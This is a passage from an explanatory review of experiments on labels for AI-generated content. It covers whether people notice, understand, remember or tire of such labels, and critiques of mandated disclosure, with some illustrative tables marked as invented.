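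In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion more directly. In July 2024, they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100. They chose policies on which few people have firm views, such as importing medicines and letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated their support again. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message and another that a human policy expert had. They told the third group nothing about the author.

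The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Among people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those told nothing. Yet the label made no detectable difference to how far people moved. Support rose 0.11 points more with the label than without it, with a plausible range from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label may therefore have modestly reduced the message's effect, but it is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of it. Judgements of accuracy and willingness to share didn't differ significantly either.

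This is strong evidence that people can know AI wrote a message and be persuaded anyway. That doesn't necessarily mean the label failed, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument for importing medicines is equally sound whoever wrote it. Readers who noted the author and then weighed the argument on its merits were reasoning well. To test whether a label helps people trust AI-written arguments to the right degree, researchers would have to include bad arguments and see whether the label helped people reject them.

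The label "Expert AI model" was also more flattering than the labels on social media. It may have impressed some readers and put off others, and an average near zero could hide both reactions. Gallegos and colleagues looked for differences by party, education, age, experience with AI and prior knowledge of the policy, and found only that older people were less persuaded by the AI label than by the human one.

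### Driving people away

Labels can also change whether people watch. In the first of two experiments in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed 371 people three short videos about AI in a mock-up of the Chinese video site Bilibili. Viewers saw either no label below the title, a clear one ("Content generated by AI") or a vague one ("Suspected AI, please verify"). They then used a seven-point scale to rate statements, such as ones about whether they intended to avoid similar videos.

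| Label | How certain viewers were of the tool that made the video | Intention to avoid such content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 3.37 |
| Clear | 5.60 | 3.67 |
| Vague | 3.76 | 4.05 |

The vague label significantly increased avoidance compared with both the clear label and no label. The difference between the clear label and no label could have been chance. Gong and colleagues attribute the effect to the discomfort of seeing a realistic video beside a hint that it may be fake. But they measured discomfort and avoidance in the same questionnaire, so they can't rule out that people who disliked the videos gave more negative answers to both sets of questions.

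Whether avoidance is good depends on the disclosure's aim. Someone who dislikes AI videos, reads a clear label and scrolls on has used the label to make a choice, but someone who leaves because the platform asked them to check the video themselves may have missed something accurate and useful. A platform that counted only views would record both the same way.

### When a label changes nothing

In an experiment, people may believe a post just as much with a label as without one. They could have missed the label, misread it, or understood it and decided that it made no difference. A researcher who measures only belief can't tell which of these happened.

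| Invented experiment | Noticed the label | Understood it | Change in belief | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label missed | 15% | 12% | None | Change its size, position or timing |
| Label misread | 80% | 20% | None | Change the wording |
| Label judged irrelevant | 80% | 70% | None | Perhaps nothing, if the post was accurate |

Gallegos and colleagues can rule out the first explanation, and largely the second, because they asked participants to say who had written the message. Most other experiments cannot rule them out as confidently. The Dais' *Human or AI*, a Canadian study that used a mock Facebook feed, found that small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, while full-screen labels worked best. This suggests the small labels failed partly because they were easy to overlook. But a full-screen label also interrupts people, and some may have taken the interruption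 itself as a warning. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted they had missed the label at first, so the effects on those who saw it may have been larger than the average effects.

When few people notice a label, a study can miss its effect on those who do. If 20% of people notice a label and it lowers belief by 15 points among them, average belief falls by only three points. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of six points, so the researchers would probably report no effect. They would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point drop.

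Analysing only the people who noticed the label can mislead, because they may differ from the rest in other ways, as the attentive viewers in the snack experiment did. Gallegos and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 1,515 people who had believed what they were told about the author or had been told nothing. The AI label still made no difference compared with no label. Compared with the human label, it reduced persuasion by 1.82 points, up from 1.04, and the larger reduction was close to statistically significant. That could be the true effect on people who accepted the label, or it could arise because people who doubted the human label differed from other readers. It is safer to report the result for everyone first, followed by the rates of noticing and comprehension.

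### Whether the route matters

Supporters of judging a disclosure by its effects argue that a regulator who wants fewer people to be fooled by fake doctors should be satisfied if fewer are, whether they read the label, glimpsed it or only half-remembered it the next day. Similarly, medicine regulators can approve a drug that saves lives before anyone fully understands how it works.

The reply is sound for the posts in the experiment, but less so for others. If viewers avoid the fake doctor because they think "AI-generated" means "false", the same belief will lead them to reject real flood footage that a resident brightened with an AI tool. Viewers who avoid him because they understand that he doesn't exist have no such reason to reject the footage. Knowing how a label worked is therefore the best guide to its effect on untested posts.

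Outcomes are also hard to turn into a legal duty, because a company controls its label but not what viewers already think of AI. If a charity clearly labelled an AI-made picture and a third of viewers still took it for a photograph, a regulator could reasonably ask for a better label. But the charity would have done nothing wrong if those viewers knew that AI had made the picture and donated anyway.

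The EU's Code of Practice gives labels a narrower purpose than researchers assumed in many of these experiments. Companies that sign the section on deployers acknowledge that labels are meant to inform people about AI's part in the content, and are "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". By that standard, the main result of Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is that 94.6% of people knew where the message came from, and the label did not fail just because the message stayed as persuasive. The drop in perceived accuracy that Wang and colleagues found would be a side effect, and possibly a sign that readers thought the label meant more than it did.

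But the European Commission's Code also gives "empowering individuals to make informed decisions" as a goal, so effects on choices are relevant too. The two statements are compatible if regulators require a label to make people aware of the content's origin, and measure belief in both true and false posts to check whether the label does harm. A label that taught most viewers that AI had made a picture would then pass the main test, but a large fall in belief in accurate posts would be a reason to change its wording.

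## The case that disclosure rarely works, however it is tested

People who judge disclosures by their display, by gaze, by memory or by their effects all assume that a good enough disclosure could pass their test, but some legal scholars doubt it. The best known are Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they collected several hundred disclosure laws from three American states, covering businesses from pawnshops to dog breeders, and surveyed the research on whether such laws work. They concluded that the laws generally fail and that better drafting won't make them work.

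Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to rules that make a company or professional give everyone the same pre-packaged information in the hope that people will then choose well. They don't claim that information never helps anyone.

### Why the sceptics expect failure

For a disclosure rule to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to deliver it properly, and people have to find it, understand it and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements".

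They argue that people often lack the background to understand even a short disclosure. Under EU guidelines, a "common" side effect is one that 1% to 10% of patients get. In research they cite, patients took the word to mean about 45% on average, and doctors about 25%. "AI-modified" could mislead people in the same way if regulators and viewers have different degrees of editing in mind.

They also argue that many people don't want to gather and weigh information. People commonly say that quality of care matters most when they choose a health plan, but fewer than 1% of patients in one survey knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. By the same logic, the 76% of people who told Höltervennhoff and colleagues that they wanted AI labels on social media might rarely use them.

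They treat the number of disclosures as their strongest argument. They describe an imaginary man, Chris Consumer, who falls asleep over his mortgage papers and misses half the football because he reads every notice he meets in a day. These include the warnings on his pills and his toaster cord, a tow-truck form, two websites' terms, and a two-page sheet about a flu jab.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, an essay introducing the pair's book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) distinguishes this "accumulation problem" from overload, or too much information in a single disclosure. Shortening a disclosure reduces overload but does little about accumulation. A two-letter AI label is about as short as a disclosure can be, so the sceptics' case against it depends almost entirely on how many labels and other notices people encounter.

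### Passing in the laboratory and failing in life

Ben-Shahar's example is the American mortgage form that Susan Kleimann tested on 858 people. He accepts that the form was an admirable improvement and tested well. But borrowers receive at least 50 forms at closing, often totaling more than 100 pages, and nobody could read them all even if each were excellent. No single agency has the power to reduce the total paperwork.

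He compares attention to common land on which too many people graze their animals. Each lawmaker who requires a disclosure leaves less attention for every other disclosure, but has no reason to consider this effect. A test in which people see only one label doesn't measure it. On this view, the label on the fake doctor could do well in a test and still fail in a feed full of labelled cartoons, holiday pictures and advertisements.

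The argument is plausible, but Ben-Shahar infers the form's failure from the size of the pile and gives no measurements of how borrowers used it. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran an experiment that measured how people respond to cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask for permission to track them online. They had 563 Americans install a browser extension that showed them banners, first on 20 websites they were told to visit and then during a week of ordinary browsing. With a neutral design, people closed 8% of the banners without choosing during the set task, and 22% while browsing for themselves.

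People paid less attention outside the test, but hiding the "reject all" button still reduced rejections in both settings, by 17.8 percentage points in the set task and 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. A laboratory result may therefore overstate a design's effect while still showing which design is better.

### What people do with privacy notices and terms

The evidence that people ignore online contracts is very strong. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

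Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join an invented social network. About 74% used a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

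Skipping these documents is reasonable. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, found that the policies of 57 out of 70 digital services would take an hour or more to read. The policies of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS ran to 123,049 words, which would take about ten hours to read.

Cookie banners are shorter, and people can't easily avoid them. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2023), in *I Refuse if You Let Me*, analysed four million responses to banners on 434 websites, mostly from Latin America. People opened the cookie or privacy policy in 0.24% of the million or so responses for which the researchers could check this. Only 647 people in the whole dataset, about one in 6,000, accepted some optional types of cookie and refused others. By contrast, in a 2024 survey by the German industry association Bitkom, cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 33% of internet users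 said they customised their choices. The two groups live in different countries, but a gap that large suggests people overstate how carefully they deal with notices.

Many people also still don't know what cookie banners do after years of seeing them. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, 52.2% of participants thought that closing a banner without choosing meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance.

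This evidence applies only partly to AI labels. A contract takes an hour to read and a cookie banner requires a decision, while a label takes only a glance. Even Chris Consumer gets one disclosure that he understands and wants, the price of his car repair. An AI label could be similar if it tells people something simple that they want to know at that moment.

Where a notice appears also affects whether people see it. People tend to ignore spots where they expect advertisements, a habit called banner blindness, so a label there can go unseen from the first day. Most readers in Wojdynski and Evans's study never looked at the label near the top of the page.

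### How response fades with repetition

Habituation is the fading of a response to something that people meet repeatedly without consequence, as when someone who moves next to a railway stops noticing the trains. To measure it, a researcher shows people many labels and records how their response changes from one to the next.

Suppose 40% of people look at the first AI label in a feed, and the share then falls towards a floor of 5%, with the gap above that floor shrinking by a tenth at each further label. The share who look at the nth label is then 5% + 35% × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

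| Labels shown so far (invented) | Look at the latest label | Average across all labels so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 28% | 34% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% |

An experiment with five labelled posts would find that 34% of people look at the label, which would be accurate for those five posts. But a regular user would see their thousandth label within months, and by then only 5% of people would look.

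A decline over time doesn't prove habituation, because people also get tired or bored. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), for example, people judged a series of news items without labels. They spotted 71.2% of fake news in their first ten answers and 60.9% in answers 21 to 30, while their ability to tell AI-written items from human ones stayed at about 56%. But some participants dropped out, and the analysis didn't follow each person separately, so part of the decline may come from a change in who was answering.

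A comparison group can rule out tiredness. One group could see 20 labelled posts, and another the same 20 posts with a label only on the last. If 10% of the first group and 35% of the second look at the final label, tiredness can't explain the gap, because both groups have seen the same number of posts. A third group could see 20 labelled posts, with the label changing colour on the last. If people start looking again, they had stopped responding to the familiar design but could still notice a new one. Psychologists treat this recovery as a sign of habituation.

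Farronato and colleagues came close to such a test. During the week of ordinary browsing, they showed half of their participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%, but the two groups accepted, rejected and closed them at similar rates. This is evidence against fatigue, though the researchers say the difference in exposure may have been too small to reveal it.

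The share of banners that people closed without choosing rose by about two percentage points a day over the week. Farronato and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people lost interest in the study. Another possible reason is that fatigue set in equally in both groups, since even the group with fewer banners saw many.

People also bring everyday habits to experiments. In the first experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most participants agreed to every request, whatever its design, perhaps because daily browsing had trained them to. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning that such habits make acceptance rates a poor measure of a banner's design. Most participants in tests of AI labels have had far less practice at ignoring those labels than at ignoring cookie banners,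 so the labels may perform better in today's tests than they will in a few years.

### The prediction of AI label fatigue

Technology companies make a narrower version of the sceptics' argument. At a December 2025 meeting, while experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, the trade association CCIA Europe warned of "labelling fatigue". Its policy manager said that if companies had to label everything, including spell-checked emails and filtered photos, "the labelling of AI content will lose all meaning" (CCIA Europe, *AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes*, 2025).

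CCIA Europe's members would save money if fewer items needed labels, and its statement gives no measurements of fatigue. The warning also fits the law badly, since Article 50(4) doesn't require a visible label on a spell-checked email. The general point is still reasonable, because a label on every trivial edit would teach people that labels rarely matter. But the more AI content goes unlabelled, the more often the implied authenticity effect can mislead people.

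Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, makes the same prediction, also without measuring fatigue, but draws a different conclusion. He wants regulators to require independent tests of whether people understand a label, repeated whenever a platform redesigns its feed, because a new layout can make a visible label easy to miss.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test that tracks whether the same people notice AI labels over weeks. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant one post, and Wang and colleagues showed each one article. Kasia Szczesna, who works on the design of AI products, mentions a 2026 study in which the effect of AI labels on sharing had dropped significantly after 18 days. But her blog post, *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, doesn't name the study or give its figures, so it is weak evidence.

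Two other experiments show that a label can fail on first exposure. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that after seeing a single article, British adults had poor recall of where a news photo had come from. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI notice that stayed above a chat for eight turns made no detectable difference to how people saw the chatbot. These results support the sceptics' general case but not the claim that repetition is to blame.

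### Disclosures that work without readers

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that disclosure would already be working if it could is also too strong, because small changes to a notice can have large effects. In August 2022, the company that supplied Jha and colleagues' data added a one-click "Reject All" button for visitors from countries under the EU's data protection law or the UK's equivalent. The share of those visitors refusing some or all cookies rose from 3.5% to 21%, while the share barely moved in regions that kept the old banner. Many people who had seemed indifferent under the old banner were only unwilling to click twice. Hardly anyone opened the policies, though, so the result doesn't show that people were well informed.

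Disclosure can also work by changing what the discloser does. Since January 2006, American food companies have had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, on nutrition labels. Many companies changed their recipes, so even shoppers who never read a label ate less trans fat. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the level of trans fats in white American adults' blood fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Labels don't explain the whole drop, because New York City and other places restricted trans fats in restaurants during those years.

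The evidence for restaurant grades, a more famous example, has held up less well. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene, which restaurants displayed to customers. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. Daniel Ho and colleagues later re-examined the evidence and attributed the apparent fall in illness largely to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the comparison.

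Disclosers can also respond badly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe an American law that makes colleges publish their crime figures. Colleges that encourage students to report crimes record more of them, and so look more dangerous than colleges that don't.

Creators who want to keep an audience might respond to AI labels by using less AI, or by using just as much and not declaring it. Copenhagen Business School reports research in which disclosure reduced engagement with posts, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of how platforms label AI content, notes that lower engagement could discourage disclosure. Hiding AI use is much easier than hiding trans fat in food, because a laboratory can measure trans fat, while platforms labelled only a third of Indicator's AI-made test posts. Labels are therefore likely to reduce AI use only where platforms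 or regulators can catch people who don't disclose.

### What would count for and against the sceptics

Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". A single AI label that kept working for years would refute that claim, but not the weaker claim that disclosure rarely works. Likewise, if people ignored one tiny grey label, that would show only that the label was bad.

A more informative trial would take AI label designs that had already done well in short tests and randomly show or hide them in people's own feeds for several months. The sceptics would be right about those labels if people who saw them recognised AI-made posts better than people who didn't in the first week but not by the third month, and if a redesign brought only another brief improvement. The result would count against the sceptics if most of the early advantage remained in the third month.

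That trial would miss any change in what creators post, because both groups would see content from the same creators. To detect such a change, researchers could track similar platforms or countries before and after some, but not all, of them began enforcing labels. If the number of deceptive AI-made posts fell where enforcement began and not elsewhere, the rule would have worked even if most viewers had stopped looking at the labels.

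## Do people notice AI labels when nobody tells them to look?

Sceptics who predict label fatigue assume that people notice AI labels. Most of the evidence that they do comes from forced exposure, in which researchers tell participants about the label or design the task so that it is hard to miss. On their own phones, people encounter labels in free viewing, where they scroll as usual and nothing directs them to the label.

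Forced-exposure studies direct participants to look at a label. Defenders reasonably argue that this makes bad wording easy to reject, since people who misread a label while staring at it won't understand it any better at a glance. Critics answer that the method skips noticing, the step at which most labels probably fail. It can show how a label affects people who have seen it, but not what share of the audience would notice it.

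Experiments differ in how strongly they force people to see a disclosure. Gallegos and colleagues told readers who had written the message. Wittenberg and colleagues left people to find the label themselves but showed them only one post. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked people to judge whether each post was true, which gave them more reason to use every clue on the screen than people have when scrolling through a feed.

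### Telling people to read the notice

Telling people to read a notice doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people on a research institute's campus to read 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written from real stories. The first four articles had no notice. On the other eight, half the participants saw one line at the top about AI's part in the article, and the other half saw a paragraph of roughly 60 words that also said a person had reviewed the article and readers could report errors. The researchers told everyone to read the notice before the article.

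In interviews after each session, six of the 40 participants (15%) said they had not noticed or not read the notice in at least one session. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 29%. The rate is probably higher among the general public, because these participants knew a lot about AI and were reading under instruction in a laboratory. The 15% counts both people who never saw the notice and people who saw it but didn't read it.

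Prajod and colleagues excluded the six from their analysis and lost gaze data for four more people. Among the remaining 30, those with the one-line notice spent 19% more time looking at the page than those with the detailed one, and their eyes made 18% more jumps. The two groups gave almost the same ratings of how hard the reading was, and their pupil size, a common sign of mental effort, was also almost the same. The researchers suggest that a short notice reveals that AI was involved without explaining how, so readers search the article for signs of it.

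The eye tracker recorded gaze over the whole page, including the notice, so the experiment measured people's reading effort, not whether they saw the notice. The detailed notice lengthened the text by about a fifth, yet people given it spent 7% less time looking at the page than participants had spent on articles with no notice. They may have skipped the notice, skimmed the article or sped up with practice, and the total time for the page can't distinguish between these explanations. With about 15 people in each group, the group given the one-line notice may also have contained slower readers.

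### Dropping the people who missed the label

Excluding the six people who never read the notice made sense for a study of how a notice changes reading. But the result is misleading as a measure of the label's effect on an audience, because it leaves out people the label didn't affect.

People who notice a label may also differ from those who miss it, as in the snack experiment. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a label without being told to look for it. In the study, 774 German adults, from a sample that matched the population on age, gender and education, read a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. For about half of them, a sentence directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Participants rated the text and drafted a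 WhatsApp message about it to a friend before the researchers asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

Of the 383 people whose text included the note, 159 (41.5%) said the text had named its author, but only 135 (35%) could say the author was ChatGPT or an AI. In the group without the note, 7% said the text had named an author, though none of them named AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to give the right answer, and each extra year of education raised the odds by about 14%.

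König and colleagues also asked how willing people were to share the information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | Average willingness to share |
|---|---|
| No note | 3.61 |
| Note, everyone | 3.65 |
| Note, people aware of the AI source | 3.34 |
| Note, people unaware of it | 3.83 |

The comparison between everyone who had the note and everyone who didn't shows no effect on willingness to share. If the researchers had dropped the people who missed the note, it would have seemed to make people less willing to share, with an average of 3.34 for those who noticed it and 3.61 for those who had no note. But people who missed the note were more willing to share than people who never had one, and a note they didn't see is unlikely to have caused that. More likely, people who overlook notes also share more readily.

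A better estimate for the people who noticed starts from the randomised comparison. If the note did nothing to people who missed it, the whole difference between the two groups must come from the 35% who noticed, so dividing the difference by that share gives the effect on them:

Effect on people who noticed = overall effect ÷ share who noticed = 0.04 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.1

This estimate is a tenth of a point in the opposite direction from the naive comparison, but it is very uncertain. The plausible range runs from a decrease of about half a point to an increase of three-quarters of a point. When only a third of people notice a label, even a sample of 774 gives little information about how it affects them.

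### A label under a news photo

Adena and colleagues gave their participants even less reason to think about labels. They asked 2,870 British adults to read an article from the news site The Conversation about protests in California. A quarter saw the original agency photograph, and another quarter saw it with the photographer's credit. The rest saw a close copy made with the image generator DALL·E. For half of this group, a line underneath called it an AI-generated image and named the tool. The researchers didn't mention AI images beforehand, because a warning would have made people scrutinise the picture. After participants had decided whether to request the site's newsletter, they were asked to answer yes or no to whether the image had been AI-generated.

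| Picture | Text beneath it | Said that AI made it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | None | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Real photograph | Photographer's credit | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| AI copy | None | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| AI copy | AI label | 51.6% | 51.6% |

Almost half of the people who saw an AI label directly under the picture still answered that AI had not made it. The share who answered correctly was 51.6% with the label and 45.8% without it. Corrected for guessing, this means the label informed about 11% of the people who would otherwise have been wrong, (0.516 − 0.458) / (1 − 0.458), though allowing for chance, the figure could be as high as a fifth or close to zero. The credit on the real photograph had a similar effect, correcting 9% of the people who would otherwise have called it AI-made.

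Participants in every group spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they weren't rushing. They may have read the text and ignored the caption, or read the caption and forgotten it within a few minutes. Adena and colleagues asked only about the image, not whether people had seen a label, so their data can't separate these explanations. Their earlier checks also asked participants about using language models, which may have made people think of AI and raised the number of "yes" answers in all four groups.

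They also divided participants by whether they had identified the picture's origin correctly. The AI picture seemed to reduce newsletter requests by about 10 percentage points among those who had and raise them by about 10 among those who hadn't. These comparisons have the same weakness as dropping people who missed a label, because someone who already distrusts a news site may be quicker to call its pictures fake and would be less likely to want its newsletter anyway. In a sounder analysis, which used only the changes in belief caused by the random assignment of labels, people who came to believe the picture was AI-made rated the outlet's quality lower, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show an effect.

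### How much the share falls

MediaScience, an advertising research company, ran a similar comparison with video. According to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*, 900 Americans watched advertisements that had no AI label, an icon label throughout, a text label throughout, text during the first three seconds, or text during the next three. Marketing Dive reports that the company has its own platform for making AI videos, so it had a commercial interest in whether labels hurt advertisements.

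The same correction for guessing puts these results beside the others.

| What people saw | Said AI made it, with label | Said AI made it, without | Informed by the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy message, researchers named the author | 94.6% | 31% | 92% |
| Nutrition text, note underneath | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| Video advertisement, text throughout | 49% | 36% | 20% |
| Video advertisement, text in seconds 1 to 3 | 46% | 36% | 16% |
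| News picture, label underneath | 51.6% | 45.8% | 11% |
| Video advertisement, text in seconds 4 to 6 | 40% | 36% | 6% |
| Video advertisement, icon throughout | 38% | 36% | 3% |

The top row comes from Gallegos and colleagues, and its gap from the other rows is too large to be explained by question wording. The order of the lower rows is much less certain because the studies used different content, and people were asked to name the author in the nutrition study but could guess in the picture study. If the five video groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, so chance could easily explain the small gains from the icon and the later text.

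The icon's result gives the many platforms and regulators that favour icons reason for caution. The icon stayed on screen for the whole advertisement, and more consumers preferred it than any other style, but those shown it were about as well informed as those shown no label. The video results can't show whether people missed the icon or saw it without knowing what it meant.

Everyone in these studies had agreed to read or watch something, and usually did so from start to finish. People who scroll past a post in two seconds will probably notice its label less often.

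### Where people look

So far there is little eye-tracking evidence on whether people look at AI labels. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a systematic review, found 23 eye-tracking studies of AI-made content, but 17 of them compared it with human-made or authentic material, which doesn't test whether people see a label. Only three of the 23 measured how quickly people first looked at a particular part of the screen.

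Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at 240 faces, half of them AI-made. Some faces had a small white label in the bottom right corner that read "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and the researchers deliberately put some labels on the wrong faces. Participants saw each face for four seconds, then rated how likely it was that AI had made it.

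Labels shortened people's fixations on the faces by about 5%. They also increased the number of fixations on AI-made faces by about 4%, but hardly changed the number on real faces. Labels made no clear difference to how soon people first looked at a face. The estimated difference was 7 milliseconds, and the data were compatible with anything from 27 milliseconds in one direction to 11 in the other.

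The last result doesn't show whether labels catch the eye, because Mitrevska and colleagues timed the first fixation after the picture appeared, wherever on the picture it fell. A viewer who looked first at the nose and then at the label would have the same time as one who never looked at the label. The extra fixations may well include some on the label, which was too far from the centre to read without moving the eyes, but the researchers didn't count those separately.

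The brain recordings suggest that people took in the labels. A response between 200 and 350 milliseconds after the face appeared tended to be larger when there was a label. A later response, which researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees, tended to be larger when the label contradicted the face's true origin, and viewers could register that contradiction only if they had read the label. Both effects were small, and their 95% intervals included zero. The viewers also knew that after every face, 240 times in all, they would have to judge whether AI had made it, which gave them a reason to check the corner for a label.

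*The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes three laboratory experiments that timed looks at the label itself in image and video advertisements. It reports that AI labels attract early fixations and draw attention away from the persuasive content. This need not contradict the result with faces, because the two teams timed different things. But each participant saw several versions, and people who have seen one label know there may be another.

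*AI Disclosure in Advertising* (Yoo and Park, 2026) found that a disclosure on Instagram-style advertisements moved people's gaze from the model's face to the product, which means that at least some viewers registered the disclosure. That experiment looked more like a feed, as did the Canadian one with a mock Facebook feed. The closest model for a proper test is still *Blending in or standing out?*, the mock-Instagram study of "Sponsored" labels. A researcher could repeat it with AI labels and change little else.

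### Evidence from real feeds

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found no AI labels at all on Instagram's website, and found that Meta's labels were often hidden until the user expanded the post's description. It also found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. Users may not have noticed the labels, or may not have cared. This is weak evidence either way, because the labels weren't randomly assigned, and creators who declare their use of AI may make different videos from those who don't.

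An advertising experiment, however, suggests that some people do notice labels. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports that telling consumers an advertisement was made with generative AI cut the share who clicked on it by 31.5%, and The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* attributes that figure to a field test. People who miss a disclosure have no reason to change their behaviour, so if the two versions reached similar audiences, at least 31.5% of those who would have clicked must have noticed it. But people about to click on an advertisement are looking at it closely, and they are a small fraction of its audience. The result doesn't show how many of the others saw the disclosure.

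Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a much larger live experiment on an Asian car-sales platform. Over nine months, 152,634 users saw different versions of the site, some with summaries of customer reviews. The summaries were either balanced or only positive, and carried an AI label, a label crediting a human editor or no label. The researchers could then compare dealer appointments and purchases across the versions. The design is good for measuring what labels do in real life, but someone about to spend $62,000, the average price of a car on the site, examines the page more carefully than someone watching videos for fun.

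Platforms could also count how many people tap a label to open the provenance information behind it. Fifteen participants in Prajod and colleagues' study wanted this kind of design, in which a short notice leads to a longer one. Anyone who taps the label has seen it, so the count would give a minimum for how many people notice it, but the true number could be far higher. Almost nobody opens the policy behind a cookie banner, though the banner is hard to miss. Surveys that ask people how often they see AI labels rely on memory. If nearly half of people can misreport a picture they saw minutes earlier, their estimates for a month of scrolling will be rough at best.

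### Can a label work without being remembered?

These memory tests understate what labels do if a label can influence people who no longer remember it, like the viewer who knew only that the supplement advertisement was dubious. The advertising field test measured clicks, not memory, so its results could reflect such an influence, but they could equally reflect people reading the disclosure and deciding not to click.

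A researcher can test whether labels influence people who don't remember them by comparing everyone who was shown a label with everyone who wasn't. In the newsletter experiment, 37.0% of people who saw the unlabelled AI picture asked for the newsletter, compared with 37.2% of those who saw it labelled. If the label influenced people who didn't remember it, that influence didn't show in this decision. In the nutrition study, the note lowered trust in the text by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance. The third of people who noticed the note could account for the whole drop if they each lowered their rating by about half a point, so the note may or may not have influenced the others.

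Influencing viewers without their noticing would also be a doubtful success for a rule meant to inform them, because trusting a picture less doesn't mean knowing where it came from. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that people can weigh a label they are aware of, and ignore it if they distrust it, but can't correct for a change in perception they never noticed. If a platform wrongly labelled a real photograph as AI-made, viewers influenced in this way would trust the photograph less without knowing they had a reason to reconsider.

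### One label in three settings

Testing the same labels in three settings would make the disagreement about forced exposure much easier to settle. Researchers would tell one group about the labels and ask them to judge each post. A second group would scroll through a mock feed for an unrelated purpose, such as choosing a post to send to a friend. A third would see the labels in their own feeds. A browser extension like the one Farronato and colleagues used for cookie banners could add the labels without the platform's help, though only on computers. Each setting would need a comparison group that saw the same posts unlabelled, and everyone would answer the same question afterwards about one AI-made picture.

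| Setting (invented results) | Informed by a text label | Informed by an icon |
|---|---|---|
| Forced exposure | 90% | 75% |
| Mock feed | 30% | 10% |
| Live feed | 15% | 5% |

With results like these, forced exposure would be a cheap and reliable way to choose between designs, but a regulator who took 90% as the share of the public informed would overestimate it sixfold. The mock feed would also overestimate that share, by a factor of two, but researchers could correct for this if the ratio held for other labels. If the icon did better than the text in the live feed, perhaps because regular users had learned to recognise it, forced exposure would have picked the wrong label, and the critics would be right that it is a poor guide to ordinary scrolling.

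The number of people needed for the live test would depend on how the question was worded. If people had to answer yes or no, and 45% said "AI" without any label, the invented live-feed results would appear as 53% for the text and 48% for the icon. The test would need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If people instead described in their own words how the picture was made, and almost nobody mentioned AI unprompted, the results would appear as 15% and 5%, and about 140 people in each group would be enough.

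## What do people think an AI label means?

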